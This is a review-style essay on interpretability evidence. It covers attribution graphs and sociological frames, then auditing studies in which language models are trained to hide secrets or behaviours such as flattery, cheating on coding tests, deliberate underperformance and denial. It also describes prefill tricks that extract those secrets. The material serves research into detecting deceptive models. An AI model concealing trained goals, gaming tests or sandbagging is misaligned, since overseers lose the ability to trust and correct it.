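Similar doubts apply to the Dallas question. At every stage of grouping, Patel and colleagues give the language model the original prompt and Gemma's three most likely next tokens, so it can infer that there should be a "Texas" group before reading any feature descriptions. Their success in finding the expected group in 97 of 100 graphs is therefore weaker evidence of what the features represent, although their tests of what happens when those features are switched off aren't affected. One could check where the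 name comes from by giving the language model the Dallas features with an unrelated prompt. If it still named a group "Texas", the name would have come from the features.

### Inscriptions and boundary objects

In *Visualization and Cognition* (1986), the sociologist Bruno Latour argued that maps, graphs and tables owe much of their persuasive power in science to being able to travel unchanged, which lets people far away compare and combine them. A Neuronpedia link fits this description well. The recipient sees the same nodes as the sender and can compare the Dallas graph with one for Oakland without knowing how to generate either.

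In *Science in Action* (1987), Latour argued that someone who keeps disputing a scientific result eventually needs their own laboratory. Neuronpedia serves that purpose for free, but a skeptic who uses it to check a shared attribution graph works with the same transcoders, labels and code as the person who shared it. The skeptic can catch a careless grouping of features but could easily miss a bad transcoder.

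Latour's account fits less well where the contents of the link change, as when Neuronpedia replaces an automatic label. Graphs that look the same in a viewer can also mean different things. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses circuit-tracer's viewer to show how one model's computation differs from another's. The edges in its graphs include effects that pass through the base model's MLP layers, so a reader who interpreted them in the usual way would mistake an indirect effect for a direct one.

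Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer studied how people can work together without agreeing on what they are doing. In *Institutional Ecology, "Translations" and Boundary Objects* (1989), they described a zoology museum in Berkeley where biologists, amateur collectors and trappers all dealt with the same specimens for their own purposes. They called things that groups share in this way boundary objects.

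Researchers can also use attribution graphs without settling what a graph proves. Lindsey and colleagues treat a graph as a set of hypotheses, while Yu and colleagues treat it as a ranking to search. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) makes a graph for each step of a model's written reasoning and looks for structural "fingerprints" of faulty steps, without directly observing the circuits involved.

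The comparison fails when someone combines the two groups' results as evidence for one claim. A biologist could study a specimen without sharing the trapper's reasons for catching it, but a claim about a Texas step depends on how each study defines a feature and an edge. Yu and colleagues describe the graph as capturing the causal structure of the computation, which is a much stronger claim than calling it a hypothesis. A review that cited both groups in support of the same circuit would overstate how much they agree.

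The museum also depended on standard records. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, had collectors note where they caught each animal and in what habitat, because he needed that information for his research. Neuronpedia's file format can record similar background, such as the transcoders and pruning thresholds used, but authors can leave it out.

### Tests with a hidden answer

Lindsey and colleagues suggest judging a method by whether it helps someone discover secret knowledge or a hidden goal that researchers have trained into a model. The researchers know the right answer in advance, so this standard doesn't depend on anyone's reading of a graph.

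An early example is *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), in which a model gives hints about a secret word but never writes it. When the word was "smile", an SAE feature for "smile" was strongly active on several tokens of its hints. The researchers could also read secret words using the logit lens, a simpler method that converts a middle layer's activations directly into likely next tokens.

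Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared more methods on three kinds of secret: a word, an encoded instruction and the user's gender. A small language model acted as the auditor and guessed the secret from whatever each method produced. To choose which SAE features to show it, the researchers used

score = average activation × log(1 / density)

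The scoring favors features that are both strong on the prompt and rare elsewhere. A feature with an average activation of 2 that is active on one token in 1,000 scores about 13.8, while one with an average of 5 that is active on half of all tokens scores only 3.5.

SAE features usually helped the auditor, but lists of tokens worked better than written feature descriptions. When the researchers asked for the secret directly, simple prompting tricks did best, such as starting the model's answer for it with "My secret is:". Such tricks succeeded more than 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. An earlier draft made methods based on activations look much better at finding the secret word, because the researchers hadn't mixed unrelated conversations into the training data and the model's activations were unrealistically full of its secret.

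*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests, and not to confess to it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses. It found the behavior 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone, and 58.0% of the time with the best tool, which used another model to write many varied text openings for the target to complete. SAEs provided little benefit overall.

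SAE features did help in one case. Some models were skeptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. On one of these models, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 of 16 with SAE features, and 15 of 16 with two of the prompting tools. In another case, the SAE tool listed a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a good clue that the model was cheating on coding tests. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed it.

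These results come from a language model reading a filtered list of features, and an experienced researcher with full feature pages might do better. The advantage of prompting also depends on how the researchers trained the target model. On the hardest group of models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), human auditors looked for models that deliberately performed badly. They didn't try SAEs because training them would have taken too long. The researchers examined SAE features afterward and remained divided on whether the features would have helped. Both that study and AuditBench used Goodfire's SAE features, so their lukewarm results are not fully independent.

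Hidden-answer tests need checking too. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the AuditBench models based on Qwen 3 14B. To pass, a model had to show its behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen did. Only seven passed, so an auditor who finds nothing in one of the other six may not be using a flawed method.

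Outside these tests, comparisons with simpler methods are mixed. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, after a small correction, a model that kept only its most active neurons predicted the original model's output better than one built from transcoders. Graphs made from neurons had lower replacement scores than graphs made from Google DeepMind's transcoders, but not lower than graphs made from another common type of transcoder. Transcoders were much better at finding specific two-word phrases. In a test of 1,500 phrases, the selected transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase about 76% of the time, while neurons almost never were.

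None of the hidden-answer tests included attribution graphs, so they can't show whether graphs are better than simpler methods at revealing something new. They also measure whether auditors find a secret, whereas a circuit claim is about how the model uses it. Someone could address both gaps with the seven Qwen models that passed the screening, since circuit-tracer already has transcoders for Qwen 3 14B. The tester would first need to check that the error nodes are no larger than in the original model, because fine-tuning may have changed the computations the transcoders have to imitate. One group of auditors could then use graphs while another spent the same time on prompting, and both would have to predict how the model would respond to new triggers and to specific interventions.
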